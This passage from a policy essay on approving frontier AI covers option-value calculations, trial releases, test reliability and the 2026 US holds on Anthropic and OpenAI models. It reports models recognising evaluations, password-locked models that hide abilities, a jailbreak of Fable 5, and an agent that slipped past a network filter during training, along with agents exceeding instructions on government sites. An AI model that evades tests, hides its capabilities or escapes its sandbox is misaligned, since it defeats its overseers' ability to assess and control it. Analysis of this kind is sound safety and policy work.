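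The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a model would be useful for two years, after which something better will replace it. There is a 95% chance that it is safe, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 a year. If it is unsafe, it yields nothing and causes harm of 20 a year for ten years, or 200 in total, which nobody can stop. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9.

If the regulator waits a year and learns the truth, it releases the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it waits a year, learns nothing and releases the model anyway, the result is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so refusing would be better.

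Now suppose someone can stop the harm after one year, so an unsafe model causes a loss of only 20. The harm in that year is as bad as before, but immediate release is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18.

| | Release now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the harm, and waiting reveals the truth | 9 | 9.5 |
| Nobody can stop the harm, and waiting reveals nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The regulator can stop the harm after a year, and waiting reveals the truth | 18 | 9.5 |

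The regulator also needs less certainty that a model is safe if it can stop the harm after release. When waiting would reveal whether the model is safe, the regulator should immediately release one it could never stop only if the chance that it is safe exceeds about 95.2%. If it could stop the model after a year, a 67% chance is enough.

The option value in the first row is 9.5, because a regulator that had to decide without new information would refuse and get nothing. But waiting beats immediate release by only 0.5, because it also gives up a year of benefits. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for businesses, which is that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

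The OECD likewise holds that uncertainty and irreversibility justify delaying public projects only if there is also a chance to learn more, as in Kaivanto's model. In the example, suppose a year of testing never fails a safe model but catches only some unsafe ones. Waiting is then better than immediate release only if the tests catch more than 95% of unsafe models. If the unstoppable loss were 20,000 instead of 200, immediate release could not be justified, and releasing a model that passed would be justified only if the tests caught at least about 99% of unsafe models.

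### Decades of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Society learns by watching, because the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

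The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The disaster causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The other rows below are calculated from their formula.

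| | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | After about 18 years | After about 9 years |
| Half of sectors have adopted | After about 35 years | After about 48 years |
| All sectors have adopted | After about 40 years | After almost 60 years |

The process is slow because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

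Society should take longer to fully adopt a better technology if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces in output. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage would be less than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

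In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. They show that a regulator can improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Like other rules for particular uses, this would do little about the dangers of a general-purpose model.

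The 40-year wait depends on the model's assumptions and should not be read as a forecast or a target. The model leaves out deaths, so the only harm from delay is lost output. If AI would cure diseases, a 40-year wait would look far worse, as it does in Bostrom's calculations. The length of the wait also depends heavily on how much people discount the future. In the model, the faster technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year and people discount future output at 4%. As these rates get closer, the best level of adoption falls towards zero.

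The model's most important assumption for a regulator is that society learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everyone does. In the slower-growth example, society spends 18 years becoming more confident in a technology that no sector has adopted. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might teach society more, but might also increase the risk.

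### Learning from use

In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman accepted that the risks of AI are real but said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The history of drugs partly supports this. Practolol's damage to patients' eyes became clear only after doctors had prescribed it widely. Similarly, no laboratory can reproduce everything that millions of people will try with an AI model.

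If the only way to learn is to release the product, waiting has no option value. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studied projects in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, such as the release of genetically modified organisms. If this were true in the two-year example, the regulator would have to choose between releasing the model now, worth 9, and never releasing it, worth nothing. Joshua Gans (2024) changed Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption so that society learns by adopting AI, and found that this can justify faster adoption, provided adoption is reversible.

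That condition limits Altman's argument. A company may learn as much from publishing a model's weights as from hosting the model, but it can change or switch off only the hosted model, not the published copies. Learning by release is therefore a good reason to release hosted models early, but not to publish weights early.

### Trial release

A regulator can also let a small number of people use a model first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this is best. Their model has one developer, two periods and a population that AI may harm whether or not they use it. The total harm is proportional to the number of users. A release in the first period may reveal how harmful the product is, and the chance of finding out is

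(number of users ÷ κ)^α,

where κ (kappa) is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. The first few users therefore teach the most. In the second period, the regulator can open the product to everyone or have it withdrawn.

If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, it is best to release the product to everyone at once. Otherwise, it is best to run a trial first. The best size for the trial depends on the expected gain from a well-informed decision later and the expected harm from each extra user now. To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose that α is 0.5, a million users would be enough to learn with certainty, and the best trial has 250,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of learning. If the expected net harm from each user doubles, the best trial shrinks to 62,500 users, and the chance of learning falls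 to 25%.

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the regulator has to impose the trial itself, because taxes don't work well when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, so the tax hardly deters it. A tax on expected harm would have to be adjusted to what the developer believes, and the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to pay less. In the model, limiting the number of users and then deciding on wider release gives the best result without anyone having to know what the developer believes. This approach also works when a company can't pay for all the damage it might cause.

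Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the idea, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. As evidence that firms will, they cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. They describe it as "precisely the form of endogenous beta testing that emerges in our framework". A 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* already contained the framework, so they did not design it to fit this case.

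The release shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a model even when no law requires a trial. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. A company might restrict a release for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from criminals or protecting its own reputation, and we can't tell from the restriction alone which reason mattered most. Under the theory, developers also run trials without regulation, but they include more people than is best for society and are too ready to go on to a full release. One restricted release can't show whether Anthropic made either mistake.

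### When a small trial is as dangerous as a full release

The case for trials depends on the assumption that fewer users means less harm. Return to the model with a 5% chance of causing an unstoppable loss of 200, and suppose that a trial with a tenth of the users reveals the truth. If an unsafe model does a tenth of the harm in the trial, the trial is worth

0.95 × (1 + 10) − 0.05 × 20 = 9.45.

This is better than immediate release and almost as good as learning the truth without any release. But if an unsafe model can do all of its harm during the trial, the trial is worth only

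0.95 × (1 + 10) − 0.05 × 200 = 0.45.

The trial then has the full risk of a release and only a tenth of the first year's benefit.

Fraud and bad medical advice probably fit the first calculation, since each user adds some harm. Loss of control fits the second, because a model might escape its operators' control with a hundred users, or before it has any. Theft of the weights is similar. The risk that someone uses the model to build a weapon falls in between. A trial with carefully chosen users could reduce that risk by much more than nine-tenths, but a trial with a random tenth of the public might still include someone dangerous.

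Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophic harm in their model, but they assume it is proportional to the number of users. As a result, when a product is too risky to release to everyone, some trial is always worthwhile, however bad the possible harm. That conclusion shouldn't be applied to harm that a single copy of a product could cause.

They also consider a first release that nobody can reverse. The best policy is then to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This differs from Fisher, for whom irreversibility is a reason to wait, because only the first period counts here and a regulator gains nothing by waiting to learn. This version is a reasonable description of a danger that no laboratory test could reveal, but it leaves out the main benefit of delay when testers can learn something before release.

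### Losses from refusal that are also permanent

Refusal also causes irreversible harm, because patients can die before a treatment arrives. A calculation of option value has to count these deaths as well as deaths from bad drugs. In the two-year example, waiting is better than immediate release by only 0.5, so an additional permanent loss from waiting of more than 0.5 would make immediate release the better choice.

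A regulator can usually end the losses from refusing a model by approving it later. If it refuses a safe model for a year, people lose a year of benefits, but if it allows a company to publish the weights of a dangerous model, no later decision will stop the harm. So even when the two choices would cause the same number of deaths in the first year, refusal leaves the regulator with more control over what happens next.

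This advantage disappears if refusal is hard to reverse in practice. A temporary ban may acquire supporters who keep it in place, and a company may disband the team that built the model. Developers may also invest less if they can't tell what the rules will be. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A regulator that reserves the right to change its decision can discourage investment in the same way, because a developer with only provisional approval can't be sure of earning back its costs.

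Rivals are perhaps the most serious complication. If a foreign competitor releases a similar model during the delay, it may win customers who never come back, or use the model to speed up its own research and extend its lead. Such a lead might not last, since customers can often switch to a better model within days, but it could grow if it speeds up further research.

In the example, suppose waiting a year lets a rival permanently take a share of the benefits the model would have brought to the regulator's own country. Waiting is then worse than immediate release if the rival takes more than about 5% of those benefits. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 200, immediate release is worth −81, and waiting is better even if the rival takes all the benefits. The exception, as with any delay, is when a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway.

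## Whether tests can tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one

A regulator has to judge whether a model is dangerous from how it performs in tests, so the power to approve models is useful only to the extent that those tests can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

### What a test result tells the regulator

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The tests flag 80 of the dangerous models and 990 of the safe ones, so only about 7% of the flagged models (80 out of 1,070) are dangerous. Of the 8,930 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% before testing.

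Most flagged models are safe here because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. A regulator that refuses every flagged model refuses about 12 safe ones for each dangerous one it stops. Refusing them all is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Above about 450 times, the regulator should also refuse the models that pass, because even their 0.2% chance of being dangerous is too high. The test result affects the decision only between those two limits, which move closer together as the tests get worse.

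| Share of dangerous models caught | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Risk in a model that passes | Harm-to-benefit ratios at which the result matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 0.2% | 12 to 450 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% | 20 to 180 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.9% | 50 to 110 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | None |

In the last row, the tests flag dangerous models no more often than safe ones. The tests' discriminating power in Kaivanto's model would be zero, compared with about 2.1 in the first row. The regulator would refuse a tenth of all models at random, and the models it approved would be as risky, on average, as those submitted. If developers could resubmit a refused model until it passed, the regulator would eventually approve every model, and the review would only delay their release.

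None of these tests would be good enough if a catastrophe were possible. As in the earlier two-year example, the tests might then have to catch about 99% of dangerous models before approving any model made sense.

### The conditions that make drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether frontier AI meets the conditions that approval relies on in medicine. One condition is that the regulator can define the product. The FDA approves a particular molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is easier to change. A developer or customer can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either step can make it more dangerous. It is unclear how much has to change before a model counts as a new product, or whether test results for one version apply to the next.

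Regulators also need a way to decide which models to review. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, would cover any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's executive order. But developers keep getting the same performance from less computation. The best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 Mistral-7B outperformed it with only 7 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

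The regulator must also know what harms to look for and how to measure them. Doctors know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and what it does to patients. Nobody has a similar list of harms for frontier AI, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to all its risks. They also warn against assuming that the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Aviation regulators can be far more exact. *Certified Safe* cites an American rule that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a space launch must not exceed 0.0001.

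AI developers do estimate some risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says the company's assessment of harmful manipulation, such as the use of models to run influence campaigns, is still at an early stage.

Even when a danger is known, a test has to measure how much the model adds to it. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and received worrying answers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues replied in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers. Their comparison is out of date, because models are now far more capable. But a test that ignores what people can already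 find elsewhere will still flag many models that add no danger.

The regulator also has to judge benefits. A drug has to work for a stated disease, but there is no agreed measure of whether a general-purpose model works. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo based on a meeting of experts, concluded that FDA-style rules fit particular applications best. One reason it gave, which Kaivanto also argued, is that a general-purpose model has too many possible harms to list in advance.

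The regulator must also be able to see that the tests took place. Drug trials are hard to hide, because companies must notify the FDA before they start, and hospitals, outside doctors and statisticians take part. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell cite research that found that five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. AI developers can test their models in private and choose which results to report.

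Developers could also cheat. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in 11 million diesel cars that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked" to seem less capable than it is unless the user enters a password. A developer could give the regulator a locked model and use the unlocked version itself.

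Outside testers could make cheating harder. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

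Approval also requires a regulator that can identify developers and enforce a ban. Frontier AI compares fairly well with drugs here, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and the data centres they need are hard to hide. *Certified Safe* describes secret training as one of the easier problems to solve, since inspectors could audit large data centres and cloud companies could verify who their customers are. But cheaper training could greatly increase the number of developers, and a company that builds on someone else's model may know too little about it to test it properly.

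Drug regulators also get help from insurers, who can refuse to pay for a drug, and doctors, who can refuse to prescribe it. AI regulators have no equivalent help. A dangerous model could also come from a country with looser rules and affect people everywhere. But competition between countries doesn't always weaken regulation. European countries used to have less demanding drug approval than the United States, and later moved towards the American standard.

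Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet, though they could develop. They see the main obstacles as enforcement and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe. The second seems harder to overcome, because even if inspectors make a company run a test, it may not measure the right thing.

### What safety tests find and miss

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had rated its Astra model in the highest category of cybersecurity risk after testing it, a rating it had given no earlier model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model would need stronger safeguards. Testing before release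 had revealed a serious danger and changed what the developer did.

Showing that a model can't do something is harder than showing that it can, because a skilled user may find a way that the testers missed. A model's behavior in situations that nobody has tested is also hard to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then paused access, designed new tests based on these failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions.

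Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why behavioural tests can mislead. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but only in ways they can think of. A model's training data may have included the test questions. The model may also have learned to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. In reports published with new models in 2026, developers described signs that some models could detect when they were being tested.

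This could make a test much worse at catching dangerous models. In the example above, suppose dangerous models recognise half of the tests and then behave like safe ones. The tests would catch 45% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and the chance that a passed model is dangerous would be about 0.6% instead of 0.2%. The signs in the 2026 reports are a reason to trust good behaviour in a test less, but they don't show that any tests missed a dangerous model, because safe models can recognise tests too.

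Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, which may be harder for the model to disguise than its answers. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought it was still unclear how much researchers could learn about large models from such methods. They recommend combining several kinds of tests, which helps most when the tests have different weaknesses.

### Harm before release

An AI model can do harm before its developer decides whether to release it, whereas a drug that fails its trials is usually never sold and harms nobody beyond the trial participants. Thieves can steal the model's weights, staff can use it inside the company, and it can act on other computers during training. A regulator that reviews models only at release has no power over any of this.

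An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how this can happen. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company was training an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to search for information. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. On 20 September it found a gap in the filter that controlled which addresses it could look up, reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

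OpenAI stopped the training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, while it checked that it had closed the gap and looked for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to pause again. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. For example, agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

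The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

As far as is known, the September incident did little harm, and OpenAI stopped the training without an order from a regulator. But the agent got past a safeguard the company had relied on, at a stage when a regulator with power only over releases could not have intervened. A more capable model might have done serious damage before anyone applied for approval.

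OpenAI now favours a check during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published while the pause was still in force, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI acknowledged that these documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities keep appearing.

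### Approval at several stages

*Certified Safe* proposes giving a regulator power over training as well as release. Its five-stage scheme is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computing it expects to use | Exempts smaller models |
| Before training | The design, predicted abilities, safety measures and security | Allows or refuses training |
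| During training | Test results for partly trained versions | Compares them with the predictions, and can order a pause |
| After training | Evidence that the model meets each requirement | Repeats some tests, and allows or refuses release |
| After release | Further test results and reports of harm | Inspects the developer, and can withdraw approval |

Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's predictions. The scheme gives developers a reason to predict accurately. A company that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them may have to stop training. For example, the regulator could order a pause if a model a third of the way through training already matched the best existing models and seemed likely to improve much further.

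These rules would give the regulator a chance to find a problem like the one at OpenAI in September. But inspectors who only read OpenAI's safety case would have seen the same mistaken assumption about internet access. To find the problem, they would have had to attack the network restrictions themselves or hire someone to do it. The power to order a pause would matter most with a developer unwilling to stop.

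More stages can also mean more mistaken refusals. Suppose a model must pass three sets of tests, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they catch 99.2% of dangerous models but also stop about 27% of safe ones. If all three miss the same dangerous models, the regulator still catches only 80%, even if the extra tests stop more safe ones. Adding stages therefore helps much more when each tests for something different, such as weak security before training and harmful behaviour afterwards.

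*Certified Safe* acknowledges that its hardest problems include deciding what a safe model must do, showing that a model does it, and dealing with secret use inside a company. A developer could copy a model as soon as training finished and let its engineers use it without approval. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting employees who report this, because a Volkswagen employee first told regulators about the software in the company's cars, against his supervisors' instructions.

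The FAA's record shows both the promise and the weaknesses of such a system. *Certified Safe* (2024) counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. It also reports that Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of these planes crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people, who are not included in the American count. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still depended on the manufacturer to tell the truth.

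### Whether approval would improve the tests

Supporters argue that approval power would itself lead to better tests, in reply to the complaint that the current ones aren't good enough. AI Now Institute argues that the FDA created a field of expertise by making companies do research and hand over the results. Before that, outsiders knew little about how drugs worked or what companies knew about them. *Certified Safe* expects a similar effect in AI, because developers who need evidence of safety to sell a model will look for better and cheaper ways to produce it.

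A developer that breaks the rules also risks losing the regulator's trust and facing slower reviews of its next model. Newer models quickly overtake older ones, so the delay could soon put it behind its competitors. This gives companies a reason to take the tests seriously even when they could get away with cheating once.

The history of drug regulation only partly supports the argument. Carpenter and Ezell say that FDA standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, helped shape the agency's system of phased trials. The FDA could require good trials partly because scientists had already worked out how to run them. Developers also sometimes improve their tests when no law makes approval depend on them, as OpenAI did with its new tests for long-running models.

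If models need approval, developers will also work hard to reduce false alarms, because they gain when a better test stops flagging their safe models. They lose sales when a better test finds a danger that the old one missed, so the regulator may have to pay for research into missed dangers itself. The regulator could measure how often tests miss something by giving testers password-locked models whose hidden abilities it already knows. The FDA has no comparable way to measure how often a drug's side effects are missed.

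Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could first learn from lighter rules, such as requiring developers to report test results and harmful incidents. American drug regulation also began without approval power. But they also see a danger in this gradual approach, because the failure that shows stricter rules are needed could be irreversible.

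## The American reviews of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from most of the companies' customers. Anthropic had already released its models, and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. These were the first American holds on frontier models, and officials had no law written for the purpose. They published almost none of their evidence, so it is hard to tell whether the holds prevented harm or were false refusals.

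### The June order and the two holds

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency measures models' hacking abilities with a classified test and decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

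The order therefore provided for testing but no veto, and one clause rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when the two holds began.

The government exercised its veto through export law. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos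 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer and OpenAI could start with only about 20 partners, which the company had not expected. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

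OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* casts doubt on this, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic's experience was probably one influence, but Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's withdrawal. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that on 3 July, while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for clearance, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

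### The alleged danger

The order against Anthropic followed a report about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials presumably feared that criminals could use such a jailbreak to reach the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people.

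Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the report was no reason to single out Fable 5. Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent such jailbreaks completely.

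Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Still, officials may have had classified evidence of a more serious problem, and Anthropic expected someone to find a broad jailbreak eventually.

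Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so part of the false refusal continued after the hold ended. If the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 5% of requests, for example, users would lose as much use of Fable 5 over 380 days as they did in the 19-day hold.

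Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one covering every foreign national. The testing scheme is also secret.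 According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it.

This secrecy makes it hard to rule out other motives. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* describes public clashes over the use of Anthropic's technology for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was another attempt to hurt the company. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. If the motive was retaliation, the hold is poor evidence of how a regulator weighs the two errors.

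### What each error might have cost

If the hold was a mistake, the loss was the extra value of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the next best models for 19 days. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But they had been able to use it for only three days, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models remained available. Neither Anthropic nor the critics estimated the size of the loss.

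*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett's "proven safe" remark, argues that holding back models would delay help with reading scans, diagnosing rare diseases and developing drugs. The earlier illustration, in which a year's delay led to a million deaths, would greatly overstate the deaths from this 19-day hold, because doctors and researchers could keep using models that were only slightly older. Scaled to 19 days, the illustration gives about 52,000 deaths.

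The loss to computer security is easier to identify. Trusted organisations were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and the order cut off their access even though the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Some American partners waited 14 days and others longer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that government control over access keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

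If the jailbreak had been serious, leaving Fable 5 available might have helped criminals break into banks or hospitals. Anthropic could have switched off the model later, but that would not have undone an attack. Suppose, as an illustration, that the hold cost users $200 million and that a major attack would cost $20 billion. The hold was then worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. It might have done so if the jailbreak gave access to abilities that no other public model had, but it could hardly have done so if criminals could get the same help from Kimi K2.7.

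It is fairer to judge officials by what they knew on 12 June. They had a new report of a possible danger, and they could restore the model at any time. A hold of a few days to check the report would have been reasonable even if the alarm was probably false. But Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and outside experts could have checked that claim quickly. Without further evidence, the case for keeping the hold for another two weeks is much weaker.

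There is no public evidence that the hold prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, but three days of public use left little time for one to appear. Prevented attacks also cannot be counted, just as nobody can count the injuries a drug would have caused if it had reached patients.

If reviews discouraged the development of new products, the effect would take much longer than 19 days to appear, because companies plan large training runs and investments well in advance. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often officials would make either error. Both mainly concerned hacking, so they provide little evidence of how officials would treat a model that might help build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.

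### What people used instead

A hold does less good if people switch to something riskier, as Mulligan argued about the untested substitutes for vaccines. Many commentators expected Anthropic's customers to switch to Chinese open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the Chinese company DeepSeek thought it was three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model around the start of the hold and contrasted it with frontier models that can "suddenly become unavailable".

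Use of Chinese models rose sharply. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. In the last week of June, its customers used 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than from American models. KrASIA attributes this partly to fear of losing access to American models without warning.

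However, the shift began well before the hold. According to Quartz (2026), companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The shift also continued after Fable 5 returned, and by mid-July Chinese models had a record 58% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter (Fortune, 2026). If the hold had been the main cause, some of those customers would probably have come back, unless they had already settled on a new supplier.

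Price better explains most of the change. Quartz quotes an OpenRouter analyst who said Chinese open models were 60–90% cheaper than their top American counterparts. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that switching to them, along with other steps, had nearly halved its AI spending. In June the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which ThePrint's *Why US companies are ditching American AI models for Chinese ones* (2026) also presents as a way to save money. Someone willing to pay $50 for Fable 5's output would have been more likely to switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 than to a model at a fourteenth of the price. The hold probably added a little to a change that was already under way.

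The order's effect abroad could last longer. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, said it was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected foreign companies and governments to reconsider which suppliers they could depend on. If these customers choose open models, American officials will have less control over how people use AI.

Open models also limit what a hold can achieve. If they are three to six months behind American models, keeping one off the market delays public access to its abilities by no more than about six months, unless other governments also act. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

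### Review time and a model's useful life

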